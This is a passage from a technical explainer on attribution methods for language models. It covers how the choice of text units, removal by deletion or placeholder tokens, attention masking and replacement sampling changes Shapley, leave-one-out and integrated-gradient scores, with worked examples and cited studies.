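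Rychener and colleagues' conclusion that removing sentences keeps a text in distribution is a little too strong, given the result for RoBERTa and the remaining distance of 4.1. A shortened text can also have an ordinary embedding but lack essential information, such as who "she" refers to. The researchers recommend larger units, such as paragraphs, for long texts whose sentences depend heavily on each other, and think words may suit short texts such as tweets.

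They also tested whether sentence units give more faithful explanations. The models had to judge whether a passage could answer a question, and the benchmark treated the sentence containing the answer as the correct explanation. The sentence-based method scored 89 out of 100 for overlap with 10 altered texts per passage. LIME, with its word scores summed within each sentence, scored 38 with 10 altered texts and 58 with 100. But the benchmark favors sentence units, because every correct explanation in it is a sentence.

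Zafar and colleagues tested the robustness of attribution scores by fine-tuning BERT twice on the same film reviews, with different random starting weights. The two classifiers agreed on 98% of the test reviews, so the scores should highlight much the same text in both if they reflect what a classifier learned. They compared the top-scoring quarter of the units in each review and found that the two sets were identical for 53% of the reviews when the units were sentences, but for none when the units were tokens.

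A second test compared the trained classifier with a copy whose final layers had random weights, so their scores should differ. The two top-scoring quarters had nothing in common in 49% of the reviews when the units were sentences, but in only 8% when they were tokens. Across four models and three datasets, sentences did better than tokens in 8 of 12 cases on the first test and 10 of 12 on the second.

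Part of this advantage comes from having so few sentences. A review contained about ten, so the top quarter was two or three. Two random sets of three sentences out of ten have none in common 29% of the time, whereas two random sets of 58 words out of 232 almost always overlap. The four cases in which tokens did better on the first test all involved Wikipedia articles, which averaged 117 sentences. This fits the idea that the small number of sentences matters, although the articles also differed from the reviews in other ways.

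Zafar and colleagues also measured variability by running SHAP ten times on the same text and model. The top-scoring quarter was more stable for sentences than for tokens in all 12 cases, by 12 to 67 percentage points. This is partly because their software sampled more than 2,000 combinations of units per run, while ten sentences have only 1,024 possible combinations, so sampling added little randomness. When they instead computed token scores and added them up by sentence, the sentence rankings were less stable than the token rankings in 8 of the 12 cases. To benefit from larger units, the analyst therefore has to remove whole sentences during the computation rather than only group the results by sentence afterward.

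When people labelled the same texts themselves, they were more accurate with sentence highlights than with token highlights, at 84% against 80% for film reviews and 65% against 61% for Wikipedia articles. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For film reviews, people were most accurate with no highlights, at 87%.

Sentences are also imprecise units. When Zafar and colleagues removed the highest-scoring units from a film review first, they had to remove 15% of the text with token units and 61% with sentence units to change BERT's prediction. The important words were spread over many sentences, so removing whole sentences also removed a lot of irrelevant text.

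Results for generative models are more mixed. *Tokengeist* (2026), a method for tracing which earlier parts of a conversation influenced an AI agent's output, compared word and sentence units on 20 conversations with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Sentences worked better for two of its three scoring methods. The third, which scores random subsets of the text, found more of the true sources with words, increasing the share found by 0.28 on one benchmark. However, it needed many more runs with words, and *Tokengeist* uses sentences by default.

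Smaller units can also make the scores worse if the number of runs stays the same. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that splitting a text into more tokens increases the number of combinations a sampling method must explore, so a fixed number of runs may be too small to recover faithful scores. One compromise is to find the important sentences first and then score the words inside them. Rychener and colleagues point out that this solves the problem of excessive computation but still produces unnatural texts, because the second step removes words.

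### Units that belong together

The prompt about Dave, the lawyer, mentions Palm Coast and Florida. If the two are separate units, removing "Florida" still leaves a city in Florida, so the model loses little information and the state gets a low leave-one-out score. Replacing only the city can produce a mismatch such as "Seattle, Florida". If the city and state form one unit, they are removed together and can be replaced with "Seattle, Washington".

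Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) explain in *groupShapley* that Shapley values split the joint contribution of correlated features among them, so an important piece of information can appear as several small scores. They suggest grouping features by their practical meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other. Grouping also saves computation. Reducing 50 features to 5 groups cuts the number of terms in the Shapley formula by a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

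However, a merged unit's score doesn't show which of its members mattered. To find out whether Palm Coast in particular suggested golf, we would need to score the city separately, and a city from the same state would be a better baseline than Seattle. Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping, and several explanations with different groupings may be informative.

Features in a group must always change together. Laberge and Pequignot (2022), in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP*, apply this rule to categories that a table stores as several yes-or-no columns. Marital status, for example, might have separate columns for "married", "single" and "divorced". Changing these columns separately could create a person who is both married and single. The same risk arises when a word or number is split into tokens that change separately.

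Table fields in a prompt are a clear case for grouping tokens. *TABSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) explains a language model that classifies table rows written as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". "Age: 50" is four tokens. Removing only the "5" would leave an age of 0, and the model's output might change because of this absurd value rather than because the age is missing. TabSHAP therefore removes each field's name and value together as one unit and leaves the surrounding instructions unchanged.

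The method compares the model's probabilities for all classes with and without certain fields. It first adds up the probabilities of tokens that express the same class, such as "Yes" and "yes". It then measures how similar the class probabilities for an incomplete row are to those for the full row, on a scale from 0 to 1. A field's raw score is the average similarity when the field is present minus the average when it is absent. The calculation uses up to 800 combinations of fields and only approximates Shapley values. The software then subtracts the lowest raw score from every score and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the final scores can't show whether a field was evidence for or against the predicted class.

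Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict income from 14 fields and heart disease from 13. When they removed the fields with the highest TabSHAP scores first, the probability of the predicted class fell faster than when they removed fields at random or in an order taken from a model based on decision trees. They didn't compare the method with removing single tokens, so the experiment doesn't measure how much grouping helped. The main support for grouping is the argument about absurd values, which is strong. Omitting a field is also risky if the model was fine-tuned only on complete rows.

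### How regrouping changes the scores

Grouping can change the scores even if the model, the text and the baseline stay the same. Suppose the target is a fraud filter's output, which is 1 if a message contains all three of the tokens "gift", "card" and "codes", and 0 otherwise. The baseline removes all three tokens.

The three tokens "gift", "card" and "codes" can be added in six orders. The target rises from 0 to 1 when the last token is added, and each token comes last in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Merging "gift" and "card" into the phrase "gift card" leaves only two orders. Each unit comes last in one of them, so "gift card" and "codes" each get 1/2. The phrase's score is therefore lower than 2/3, the sum of its tokens' earlier scores.

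Merging changes the score because it removes some of the orders. While the tokens were separate, "codes" could come between "gift" and "card", and in those orders one of the other two tokens always got the credit. After merging, "codes" can only come before or after the whole phrase, so its score rises from 1/3 to 1/2 although nothing about "codes" has changed.

Integrated gradients behaves differently. It needs a smooth function, and $f = x_1x_2x_3$ equals 1 when all three inputs are 1 and 0 when any of them is 0. Along the straight line from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$, all three inputs equal $\alpha$, so the gradient for each is $\alpha^2$ and each score is

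$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \alpha^2 \, d\alpha = \frac13$$

The first two inputs together get 2/3. Grouping them does not change the line or the gradients along it, so a group's score is always the sum of its members' scores.

Leave-one-out instead gives each token a score of 1, because removing any one token lowers the target from 1 to 0. The phrase "gift card" also scores 1, because removing it lowers the target by the same amount.

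| Method | Each token separately | "gift card" as one unit | "codes" beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| integrated gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Leave-one-out scores can also rise when units merge. In the film review, "superb" and "wonderful" each scored 0, but as a single unit they would score 3.

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) shows when merging features matters for Shapley values. The paper splits the target into the effects of single features and the extra effects of pairs, triples and larger sets. Shapley values divide each extra effect equally among the features involved. If an effect needs one feature from each of two groups, each group gets half of it with or without merging. Merging can change the result only through effects that involve three or more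 features.

For an effect of size 1 that needs $m$ tokens, merging $k$ of them into one unit gives

$$\text{sum of the token scores} = \frac{k}{m}, \qquad \text{score of the merged unit} = \frac{1}{m-k+1}$$

With $m = 3$ and $k = 2$, these values are the 2/3 and 1/2 from the fraud filter. The gap can be much wider. If a model responds only when ten tokens are all present, and nine of them form one phrase, the phrase gets 9/10 when its tokens' scores are added and 1/2 when it is scored as a merged unit. Language models combine many words at once, so such gaps may well be common in practice.

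Jullum and colleagues prefer the merged score because it is a true Shapley value for the chosen groups and takes less time, since the software doesn't have to score each member. *The Shapley group value* (2014), a work on game theory, likewise values a group by treating its players as one. These are good reasons to merge, but they assume the groups have already been chosen. In the fraud filter, the phrase's score should be 1/2 if the analyst wants to compare the phrase with "codes", and 2/3 if all three tokens count separately. Analysts should choose the units before computing the scores, and report whether they merged the members of larger units beforehand or added up the members' scores afterwards.

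### Adding and averaging token scores

Integrated gradients produces a score for each token, but people often want scores for words or sentences. The usual choices are to add the token scores within each sentence or to average them. Adding preserves completeness, because every token's score still counts once towards the total. Averaging breaks completeness and can reverse a ranking. For example, a 20-token sentence with a total of 0.60 ranks above a 4-token sentence with a total of 0.40 when scores are added, but below it when they are averaged, because the averages are 0.03 and 0.10.

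The sum of a sentence's token scores better measures how much the sentence contributed. The average measures the contribution per token, which is useful for finding short passages with a lot of influence. Either score can be near zero when a sentence contains one strongly positive word and one strongly negative word, so it is worth checking the token scores before dismissing a sentence.

Zafar and colleagues added token scores to get sentence scores, but averaged the scores of word fragments when they highlighted whole words for people. In an invented example, the text is "severe ailments" and the target is 1 if both words are complete and 0 otherwise. "Severe" is one token and "ailments" is three, so each of the four tokens has a Shapley value of 1/4. Adding the token values gives "ailments" 3/4 and "severe" 1/4, a difference that comes entirely from the tokenizer. Averaging them gives each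 word 1/4, which treats the words equally but accounts for only half of the total. Using words as the units from the start gives each word 1/2.

For Shapley values, it is best to merge the tokens before computing scores, if there is enough compute. Merging first is even more clearly the better choice for leave-one-out, since scoring a sentence takes just one extra run without that sentence. The sum of its tokens' leave-one-out scores is harder to interpret. For example, the scores for "gift" and "card" sum to 2, although removing the whole phrase changes the target by only 1.

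### Changing the encoding to change the ranking

If scores depend on how someone divides and represents the input, that person can choose a representation that gives a convenient result. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with US census data and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with a score of 0.99. Dividing ages into 12 ranges and replacing each age with the median of its range, without changing the model, reduced age's score to 0.37 and its rank to fifth.

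Someone who wants to hide discrimination can search for the age ranges that make age look least important. Hwang and colleagues did this with an optimization program, requiring the explanations to match the model's decisions at least as often as they did with equal-width ranges. The explanations matched at least 88% of decisions, depending on the dataset and the number of ranges. Race required no search over ranges, because merging the categories "White" and "Black" in a second dataset, about public health insurance, brought its importance close to zero while the explanations matched 98% of the decisions.

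In other experiments, they trained a new model for each encoding, and the rank of age changed by as much as 20 places. That result is less troubling, because a model that receives only coarse age ranges may actually use age less. The experiments with a fixed model are a stronger warning because the explanation changed even though the model stayed the same.

All of this evidence concerns tabular data and models built from decision trees, not prompts. But a prompt gives its author at least as much freedom, for example to write "age:under_50" instead of "age:30", or to merge age and occupation into a single unit called "applicant details". An auditor who receives only the finished scores can't detect either choice. With access to the model and the original prompt, the auditor could give age its own unit and recompute the scores.

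## Removing text by deletion or placeholder

Once the units are chosen, an attribution method has to run the model without some of them. Language models have no standard input for an absent word, so software has to imitate absence. Take the sentence "The film was not good", and suppose that each word is one token. There are four basic ways to take out "not" without writing a new word:

| Method | What the model receives | Position of "good" |
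|---|---|---|
| deletion | The film was good | 4 |
| placeholder token | "The film was", a special token, "good" | 5 |
| zeroed embedding | "The film was", a vector of zeros, "good" | 5 |
| blocked attention | all five tokens, but no other position can read "not" | 5 |

### Deletion

Only deletion can leave the model with ordinary text. Deleting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves "The film was good", a common kind of sentence, so the model's output is unlikely to be erratic. Deleting "good" works less well because it leaves an unfinished sentence, "The film was not".

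Deletion also moves every later word forward. Models encode word order by adding position information to the embeddings or by making attention depend on the distance between tokens. A shift of one position hardly matters, but deleting a 300-token paragraph brings everything after it 300 positions closer to everything before it, and part of the paragraph's score may come from that shift. Leftover spaces and commas can also change how the tokenizer splits neighbouring words, so it helps to tidy the text before running the model.

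Keeping the length fixed isn't automatically safer. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, explained how uncertain a language model was about its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. They wrote questions about fictional medical conditions, with and without a decisive test result. In one case, adding the result lowered the uncertainty by 0.48 when the model processed both prompts normally. They then padded the shorter prompt to the length of the longer one, lining up the shared text and keeping the longer prompt's position settings. Compared with this padded version, adding the result raised the uncertainty by 0.003.

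In the four cases tested, the stretching changed the difference by 0.20 to 0.54. The stretching could also drop or repeat some tokens, so the padding may not be the only cause. Running the shorter prompt both ways shows the problem before anyone computes a score.

### What placeholder tokens mean to a model

Replacing text with a placeholder token keeps the input's length and the other tokens' positions, but the placeholder has an embedding like any other token. Its effect depends on whether and how it appeared in training.

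The unknown-word token stands for words that the tokenizer cannot represent. A model that saw it in training will probably treat it as a rare word rather than as a missing word. Many newer tokenizers can build any text from single bytes and never produce this token, so its embedding may be untrained.

[MASK] is the obvious placeholder for BERT and other masked language models, but it represents an unknown word, which the model can partly fill in. In "The film was [MASK] good", for example, the model may infer "very" or "really".

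Padding tokens bring short texts up to the length of the longest text in a batch. Software normally hides them with an attention mask, a list of ones and zeros that determines which positions the model reads, and leaves them out of the loss, the error that training reduces. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) therefore avoids using the end-of-sequence token as padding, since the model would never learn when to stop. Masking also makes padding a doubtful placeholder for removed text. If the mask always hid the token in training, its embedding had little or no chance to acquire a useful meaning as an input. An analyst who replaces "not" with a visible padding token would then be giving the model an unfamiliar vector.

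Many autoregressive models are trained on documents separated by an end-of-sequence token, so using this token as a placeholder marks a document boundary where there is none. If it replaces a word between "The film was" and "good", the model may largely disregard the first three words. A placeholder that systematically shifts predictions in this way causes missingness bias.

### Why autoregressive models have no blank

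Autoregressive models learn from ordinary text, which does not mark where a word is missing. If a writer leaves out "not" after "was", the next word directly follows "was". The model therefore learns to treat the tokens it sees in training as text or as markers, such as the end of a document, and learns no meaning for tokens that never occur. This training does not teach the model that any token means "ignore this position".

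Typing "[MASK]" into the prompt doesn't help if the tokenizer lacks that special token. The tokenizer splits the string into ordinary pieces, such as a bracket and the word "MASK", which the model processes as part of the text.

Two recent papers by overlapping groups of researchers nevertheless describe [MASK] as a clean way to remove words from autoregressive models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies how small changes in a prompt's format affect 50 open models, says that replacing a word with a dedicated [MASK] token cancels its meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) says the same about GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA. Both papers argue that zeros and average values add artificial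 information, while token replacement is standard for text. However, even when the method is standard, the model may never have learned to ignore the replacement token.

The token Qin and colleagues used varied by model. They used the unknown-word token for Llama 2 7B and Mistral, a reserved token for Llama 3 8B, and an end-of-turn token for one Llama-based model. For OLMo 2 and most Qwen models, they used the end-of-text token, which is also the padding token. For Qwen3 8B and 14B, they used a token meant for padding images. None of these is a [MASK] token that the model learned to fill in.

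This matters most when the paper compares models. It concludes that larger models are less sensitive to prompt format, but its Qwen3 series changes placeholder at 8B and changes back at 32B. Some of the difference between the 4B and 8B models could come from the change of placeholder. The Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 series each use one token throughout, so they are a sounder basis for the comparison.

GPT-2 has even fewer candidate placeholders, because its tokenizer has only one special token, which marks the end of a text. The placeholder has to be that token, a piece of ordinary text, or a new token with an untrained embedding.

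### Why a vector of zeros is not nothing

*What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) explains text classifiers by multiplying each token's embedding by a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 0 removes the token and leaves a vector of zeros. This scaling requires no new vocabulary token and allows partial removal, which is useful for gradient-based methods.

However, a vector of zeros still affects the other words. *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* (2026) argues that inserting a true null token should leave the outputs at all existing positions unchanged, and notes that standard attention fails this requirement. It fails because each position scores the positions it can read, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The position then takes in a weighted average of the information at those positions.

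Suppose the attention scores from "good" have exponentials of 4 for "not", 3 for "film" and 1 for "good" itself, and practically 0 for the other words. The weights are then 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. If the embedding of "not" is replaced with zero, its score in a simple attention layer becomes 0. Since $e^0 = 1$, the weights become 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The zero vector adds no information, but it still takes a fifth of the attention, so "good" receives less from the other positions than it would if "not" were deleted.

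The empty position doesn't stay empty either. Its own attention scores are all zero, so it receives an equal mixture of every position it can attend to, and later words can attend to that mixture from the second layer onwards. In models that add position vectors to the embeddings, the input at that position may not be zero to begin with.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, show how much the choice between zeros and padding can matter. They removed the tokens that their attribution methods ranked highest and calculated a summary score for the drop in the log probability of the correct next word. For one of these methods on a set of narrative passages, Gemma-3 4B scored 1.81 with zeros and 0.52 with visible padding, while Qwen2.5 3B scored 1.41 with zeros and 1.86 with padding. For each model, the same tokens were removed in both conditions, so the placeholder accounts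 for the difference. On a translation test with Gemma-3 4B, the choice of placeholder also changed which attribution method scored best.

### Attention sinks

Liu and colleagues avoided beginning-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens as placeholders because these can become attention sinks, tokens that draw attention regardless of their meaning. But the padding token they chose for Qwen models is also the end-of-sequence token, so the precaution failed for that family.

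Attention sinks arise partly because attention weights have to add up to 1. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights, and a head has to distribute all of its attention even when no word is relevant to it. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements of a 15-billion-parameter model that sent 46.7% of its attention to the first token, averaged across all layers, and 83% in one layer.

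In an autoregressive model, every later position can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that this makes the first token a stable anchor, and that training encourages the model to send surplus attention there.

A sink used as a placeholder may still affect how the model processes the other words. *BOS Summary* (2026) describes research that interprets the sink as an implicit "no-op", an operation that does nothing, which limits how much information the model mixes between positions. A head uses a sink when it has little to take from other words, but a second sink in the middle of "The film was not good" could also draw attention away from "film" in heads that would otherwise use it. The same paper cites evidence that sinks carry global information about the input, so they may not be inert.

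Tokens meant as blanks can also become attention sinks. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) treats padding in images as a sink and sets padding tokens' attention scores to zero. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that sinks often fall on mask tokens and whitespace in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked positions over several steps. These models are trained on mask tokens, so training a model to recognise a blank does not guarantee that the blank is harmless.

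Removing an existing sink is also risky. Models that process long streams of text can break down when software drops the first few tokens from memory. This is another reason to leave the beginning-of-text marker in place. If there is no marker, the first word may serve as the sink, and its score may reflect that role more than its meaning.

### Blocking attention to a unit

Instead of replacing "not", software can stop every other position from reading it. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, do this with a continuous attention mask. Each token $j$ has a removal weight $w_j$ between 0, which keeps it, and 1, which removes it. The information that position $t$ takes in through an attention head is

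$$o_t = \frac{\sum_j M_{tj}\,(1-w_j)\,e^{a_{tj}}\,u_j}{\sum_j M_{tj}\,(1-w_j)\,e^{a_{tj}}}$$

Here $a_{tj}$ is the score that position $t$ gives to position $j$, and $u_j$ is the information at $j$. $M_{tj}$ is 1 if the model's design allows $t$ to read $j$, and 0 otherwise. With the scores from the example above, the attention weights of "good" are:

| Treatment of "not" | "not" | "film" | "good" |
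|---|---|---|---|
| kept ($w = 0$) | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| half removed ($w = 0.5$) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| removed ($w = 1$) | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| embedding zeroed | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 |

At $w = 1$, "not" disappears from both sums, so the remaining weights are the same as if the word had never been there. In the first layer, the other positions start with the same embeddings as they would without "not" and attend to the same remaining tokens. The rest of the layer processes each position separately, so their outputs also match. These outputs are the inputs to the second layer, so the same argument applies there and in every later layer. The final target is therefore exactly the one needed for a leave-one-out score, provided that the comparison keeps the other tokens at their original positions.

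Attention to the removed token has to be blocked in every head and every layer. If only the last position is blocked from attending to "not", the position of "good" can still attend to it and pass its information to the last position. Each position also needs at least one token it can attend to, such as the beginning-of-text marker, because otherwise the softmax divides zero by zero.

Blocking attention to a word can give a different result from deleting it from the prompt. Blocking the word at position 4 leaves "good" at position 5, whereas deleting it moves "good" to position 4. Because blocking doesn't move the other words, it isolates the information in the blocked word. Deletion suits someone who plans to shorten the prompt. A long run of unused positions may be unusual input for the model, because ordinary training text has no such gaps.

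Many libraries let users supply an attention mask, and setting its entry for "not" to zero has the same effect if the mask applies in every layer. Some software computes position numbers from the mask and renumbers the tokens after "not" to leave no gap, so the analyst should check those numbers as well.

Liaw and colleagues instead need the values between 0 and 1 to estimate all the leave-one-out results together, using derivatives of the target with respect to the removal weights. If the target is smooth enough, the number of model evaluations needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the number of tokens. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with a question and 12 short passages, one of which contained the answer. Removing that passage lowered the response's log probability the most. They acknowledge that testing each passage directly may be faster at this size, and that researchers have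 no agreed way to partially remove a token. A half-removed word doesn't correspond to any text, so its result helps with the calculation but isn't itself a leave-one-out result.

### When only an API is available

An API usually accepts and returns text, sometimes with probabilities. It gives no access to embeddings or attention, and if the analyst types the name of a special token, the API usually treats it as ordinary text or returns an error. The analyst is therefore limited to deleting text, replacing it with a visible placeholder such as "[redacted]" or a row of underscores, or writing replacement text.

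A visible placeholder preserves the sentence's structure, but the model treats it as content. "[Redacted]" may suggest that the missing words were sensitive, while underscores may lead the model to fill the gap. Deletion is usually better for whole sentences because the remaining text often still sounds natural. For single words, it is worth trying both deletion and at least one visible placeholder. If they produce different rankings, the result depends on the removal method and shouldn't be presented as a property of the word alone.

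| Option | What it preserves | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| deletion | ordinary text without special symbols | later words move and grammar may break |
| unknown-word token | length and positions | the model treats it as a rare word or has no training on it |
| [MASK] | length and positions | masked models guess the word; autoregressive models normally lack the token |
| visible padding token | length and positions | its embedding may be untrained |
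| end-of-sequence token | length and positions | it signals a new document or becomes an attention sink |
| zeroed embedding | length and positions | the empty position still takes attention and passes on information |
| blocked attention | positions of all other tokens | it leaves a gap in the positions and requires access to the model |
| visible text such as "[redacted]" | sentence structure | the model reads it as content |

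## Replacing text with other text

A model processes "[redacted]" as content, so an analyst may prefer to choose the replacement text deliberately. The analyst can replace a unit with ordinary text of the same kind, such as one city's name with another's, so that the altered prompt is still something a person might write. The meaning of the score then depends on where the replacement came from.

### Filling in a template

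Miglani and colleagues turned the prompt about Dave the lawyer into a template with five blanks: "{name} lives in {city}, {state} and is a {occupation}. {pronoun} personal interests include". In the simplest version, each blank has one original value and one baseline: "Dave" and "Sarah", "Palm Coast" and "Seattle", "FL" and "WA", "lawyer" and "doctor", and "His" and "Her". If the user supplies no baselines, Captum inserts empty strings. Its tutorial *Llama2 LLM Attribution* warns that removing the name then leaves the prompt without a subject.

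The template can also be a function that adjusts the surrounding text. Miglani and colleagues used one for a prompt with four example film reviews and their labels. When no examples remained, the function dropped the sentence that introduced them. All four examples, even the one positive review, had negative Shapley values for the answer "Positive", with a sum of −0.56. If the target is the log probability, which is Captum's default, the examples together made "Positive" about 43% less probable than without them.

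For Dave, they fixed the response as "playing golf, hiking, and cooking" and computed these Shapley values:

| Unit | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | +0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | +1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | +0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | +0.76 | −0.20 | +0.03 |
| His | +0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

Both "Dave" and "His" have positive scores for golfing and negative scores for cooking, which Miglani and colleagues describe as a potentially biased association. The golfing column adds up to 3.13, so golfing was roughly 23 times as probable for Dave as for a typical person in the replacement prompts. The model predicts each activity after reading the ones before it, so a negative score for hiking means that the unit made hiking less likely as the next activity after golf.

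### One alternative or several

Miglani and colleagues drew the replacements from short lists, so these scores are averages over several replacements, not comparisons with Sarah the doctor from Seattle alone. The +0.76 for "lawyer" averages comparisons with a doctor, an engineer, a teacher, a technician and a plumber. Such an average can hide large differences. If "lawyer" scored 0.1 against "doctor" and 1.4 against "plumber", the average of the two would be 0.75, even though replacing "lawyer" with "doctor" barely changes the model's output.

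The list for the name and pronoun contains two pairs, "Sarah" with "Her" and "John" with "His". When the software draws the John pair, it replaces "His" with "His", which has no effect on the score. The pronoun's score of +0.22 is therefore an average of zero and the effect of changing "His" to "Her", which must be about +0.44. A list without the John pair would better measure the effect of gender.

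Random draws also add noise. According to its source code, Captum draws new replacements for every altered prompt. When two prompts differ in whether they keep "lawyer", one may therefore also mention Seattle and the other Boston, and the effect of the city ends up in the score for "lawyer". This noise averages out over many draws, but Captum runs the calculation only once by default, according to its *LLM Attribution Classes*. The tutorial uses three runs, too few for a leave-one-out score to include all five occupations. For short lists like these, trying every replacement and averaging the results is better.

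### Averaging over a language model's suggestions

Hand-written lists work for cities and occupations, but free text rarely has such an obvious set of alternatives. A language model can suggest them instead. Let $x_{\setminus i}$ be the text without unit $i$, and let $p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus i})$ be the probability that the language model gives to the replacement $\tilde{x}_i$. The target without the unit is then a weighted average:

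$$f(x_{\setminus i}) \approx \sum_{\tilde{x}_i} p(\tilde{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{\setminus i}, \tilde{x}_i)$$

The score is the target for the original text minus this average. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) estimates the average by sampling. The method hides a word, draws 100 replacements from BERT, runs the classifier on each resulting text and averages the probabilities.

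One of their examples is the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which a classifier correctly labelled negative. Deleting "forced" changed the prediction little, because the remaining words are negative. But BERT's suggested replacements included "warm" and "beautiful", and with either of these the classifier was more than 99.9% sure that the review was positive. Other replacements, such as "cold" and "old", left the prediction negative. "Forced" therefore got a high score from this method and a low one from the others they tried.

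The example also shows a weakness of natural-looking replacements. "Beautiful, familiar and thoroughly condescending" is grammatical, but few people would write it or call it praise. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that a language model can produce correct sentences that make no sense for the task. They also compute the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs across the replacements. This is worth reporting next to the score because it shows when an average combines very different results.

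On film reviews, scores from replacement had an average correlation of 0.52 with scores from deletion. The correlation was 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and only 0.25 for judging whether sentences are grammatical. Replacement therefore produces different explanations from deletion, but these correlations don't show whether they are better.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, use the same average but calculate it without random sampling:

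1. Hide one token and let BERT assign a probability to each of the 30,522 tokens in its vocabulary.
2. Discard every candidate with a probability of 0.00001 or less.
3. Insert each remaining candidate, run the classifier, and average its outputs using BERT's probabilities as weights.
4. Subtract the log-odds of this average from the log-odds of the original prediction.

Step 2 reduced the candidates to 791 on average, and the scores still had a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary. With a threshold of 0.001, 33 candidates remained and the correlation was 0.993.

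In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the probability of a positive label from 0.979 to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977. Replacing it with "not" gave 0.457, but BERT assigned "not" such a low probability there that it hardly affected the weighted average. Across 500 explanations, words that people had labelled neutral got an average score of 0.053 with this weighted averaging and 0.175 with padding.

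The attribution also depends on whether the software averages probabilities or changes in log probability across replacements. Suppose a classifier's output is 0.9 with the original word, and two equally likely replacements give 0.9 and 0.009. Averaging these two probabilities gives about 0.45, so the log probability falls by 0.68. Averaging the two changes in log probability, as Captum does, gives a fall of 2.30. A single extreme replacement can dominate an average of log probability changes.

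The choice of language model also affected the scores. Kim and colleagues gave BERT extra training on film reviews, and the score of "film" in one review fell from 0.256 to 0.007, while "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321. They consider this an improvement, since neither word expresses an opinion. But the classifier did not change, so the scores probably fell because BERT had become better at guessing the hidden words.

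### When the replacement restores the word

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, argue that this is a basic flaw. If the language model guesses the hidden word, the "removed" version is the original text, and the comparison shows no change. Let $q$ be the probability that it restores the word, and let $m$ be the classifier's average output for all other suggestions. As a difference in probabilities, the score is

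$$f(x) - \big[q f(x) + (1-q)m\big] = (1-q)\big[f(x) - m\big]$$

When a word is fully predictable, a perfect language model gives it probability $q = 1$, so the word scores zero no matter how much the classifier depends on it.

The clearest example is a pair of sentences, one about people preparing hot air balloons for takeoff and the other about people preparing cars for racing. The classifier has to recognise that they contradict each other. When one word at a time was hidden, BERT restored "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, "air" with 0.988 and "balloons" with 0.963. For "balloons", another 0.028 went to "balloon", which means nearly the same. All three words had attribution scores close to zero, and the scores remained close to zero in three tests with random weights in the classifier's last layer.

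BERT often predicts the original word. That word was its first choice 49% of the time in film reviews, 59% in sentence pairs and 65% in longer passages with questions. When BERT was right, it gave the word an average probability of between 0.81 and 0.86. Pham and colleagues conclude that the score of such a word can't exceed about 0.19. That limit follows from the formula above, but it doesn't apply to the log-odds scores that input marginalization uses. If the original output is 0.999 and every other suggestion lowers it to 0, the log-odds score (using base 2, as Kim and colleagues do) is still 7.9 at $q = 0.81$, but only 0.4 at $q = 0.9997$. The objection is therefore very strong for "hot" and weaker for a typical word that BERT gets right.

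A score near zero isn't always wrong. Harbecke and Alt interpret their score as the value of the information a word adds, and "hot" adds almost none next to "air balloons". But someone debugging a classifier wants to know which words it uses, and the score is misleading for that purpose.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether input marginalization beats leave-one-out with plain deletion. Kim and colleagues had reported that it did better than padding and the unknown-word token when they replaced the highest-scoring words with BERT's suggestions and measured how fast the prediction changed. Pham and colleagues reproduced this result, then repeated the test with deletion:

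| Words removed by | Data | Input marginalization | Leave-one-out with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's suggestions | film reviews | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| BERT's suggestions | sentence pairs | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| deletion | film reviews | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| deletion | sentence pairs | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Lower numbers are better. Each method does best when the test removes words the same way the method does, so this comparison can't show which method is more faithful.

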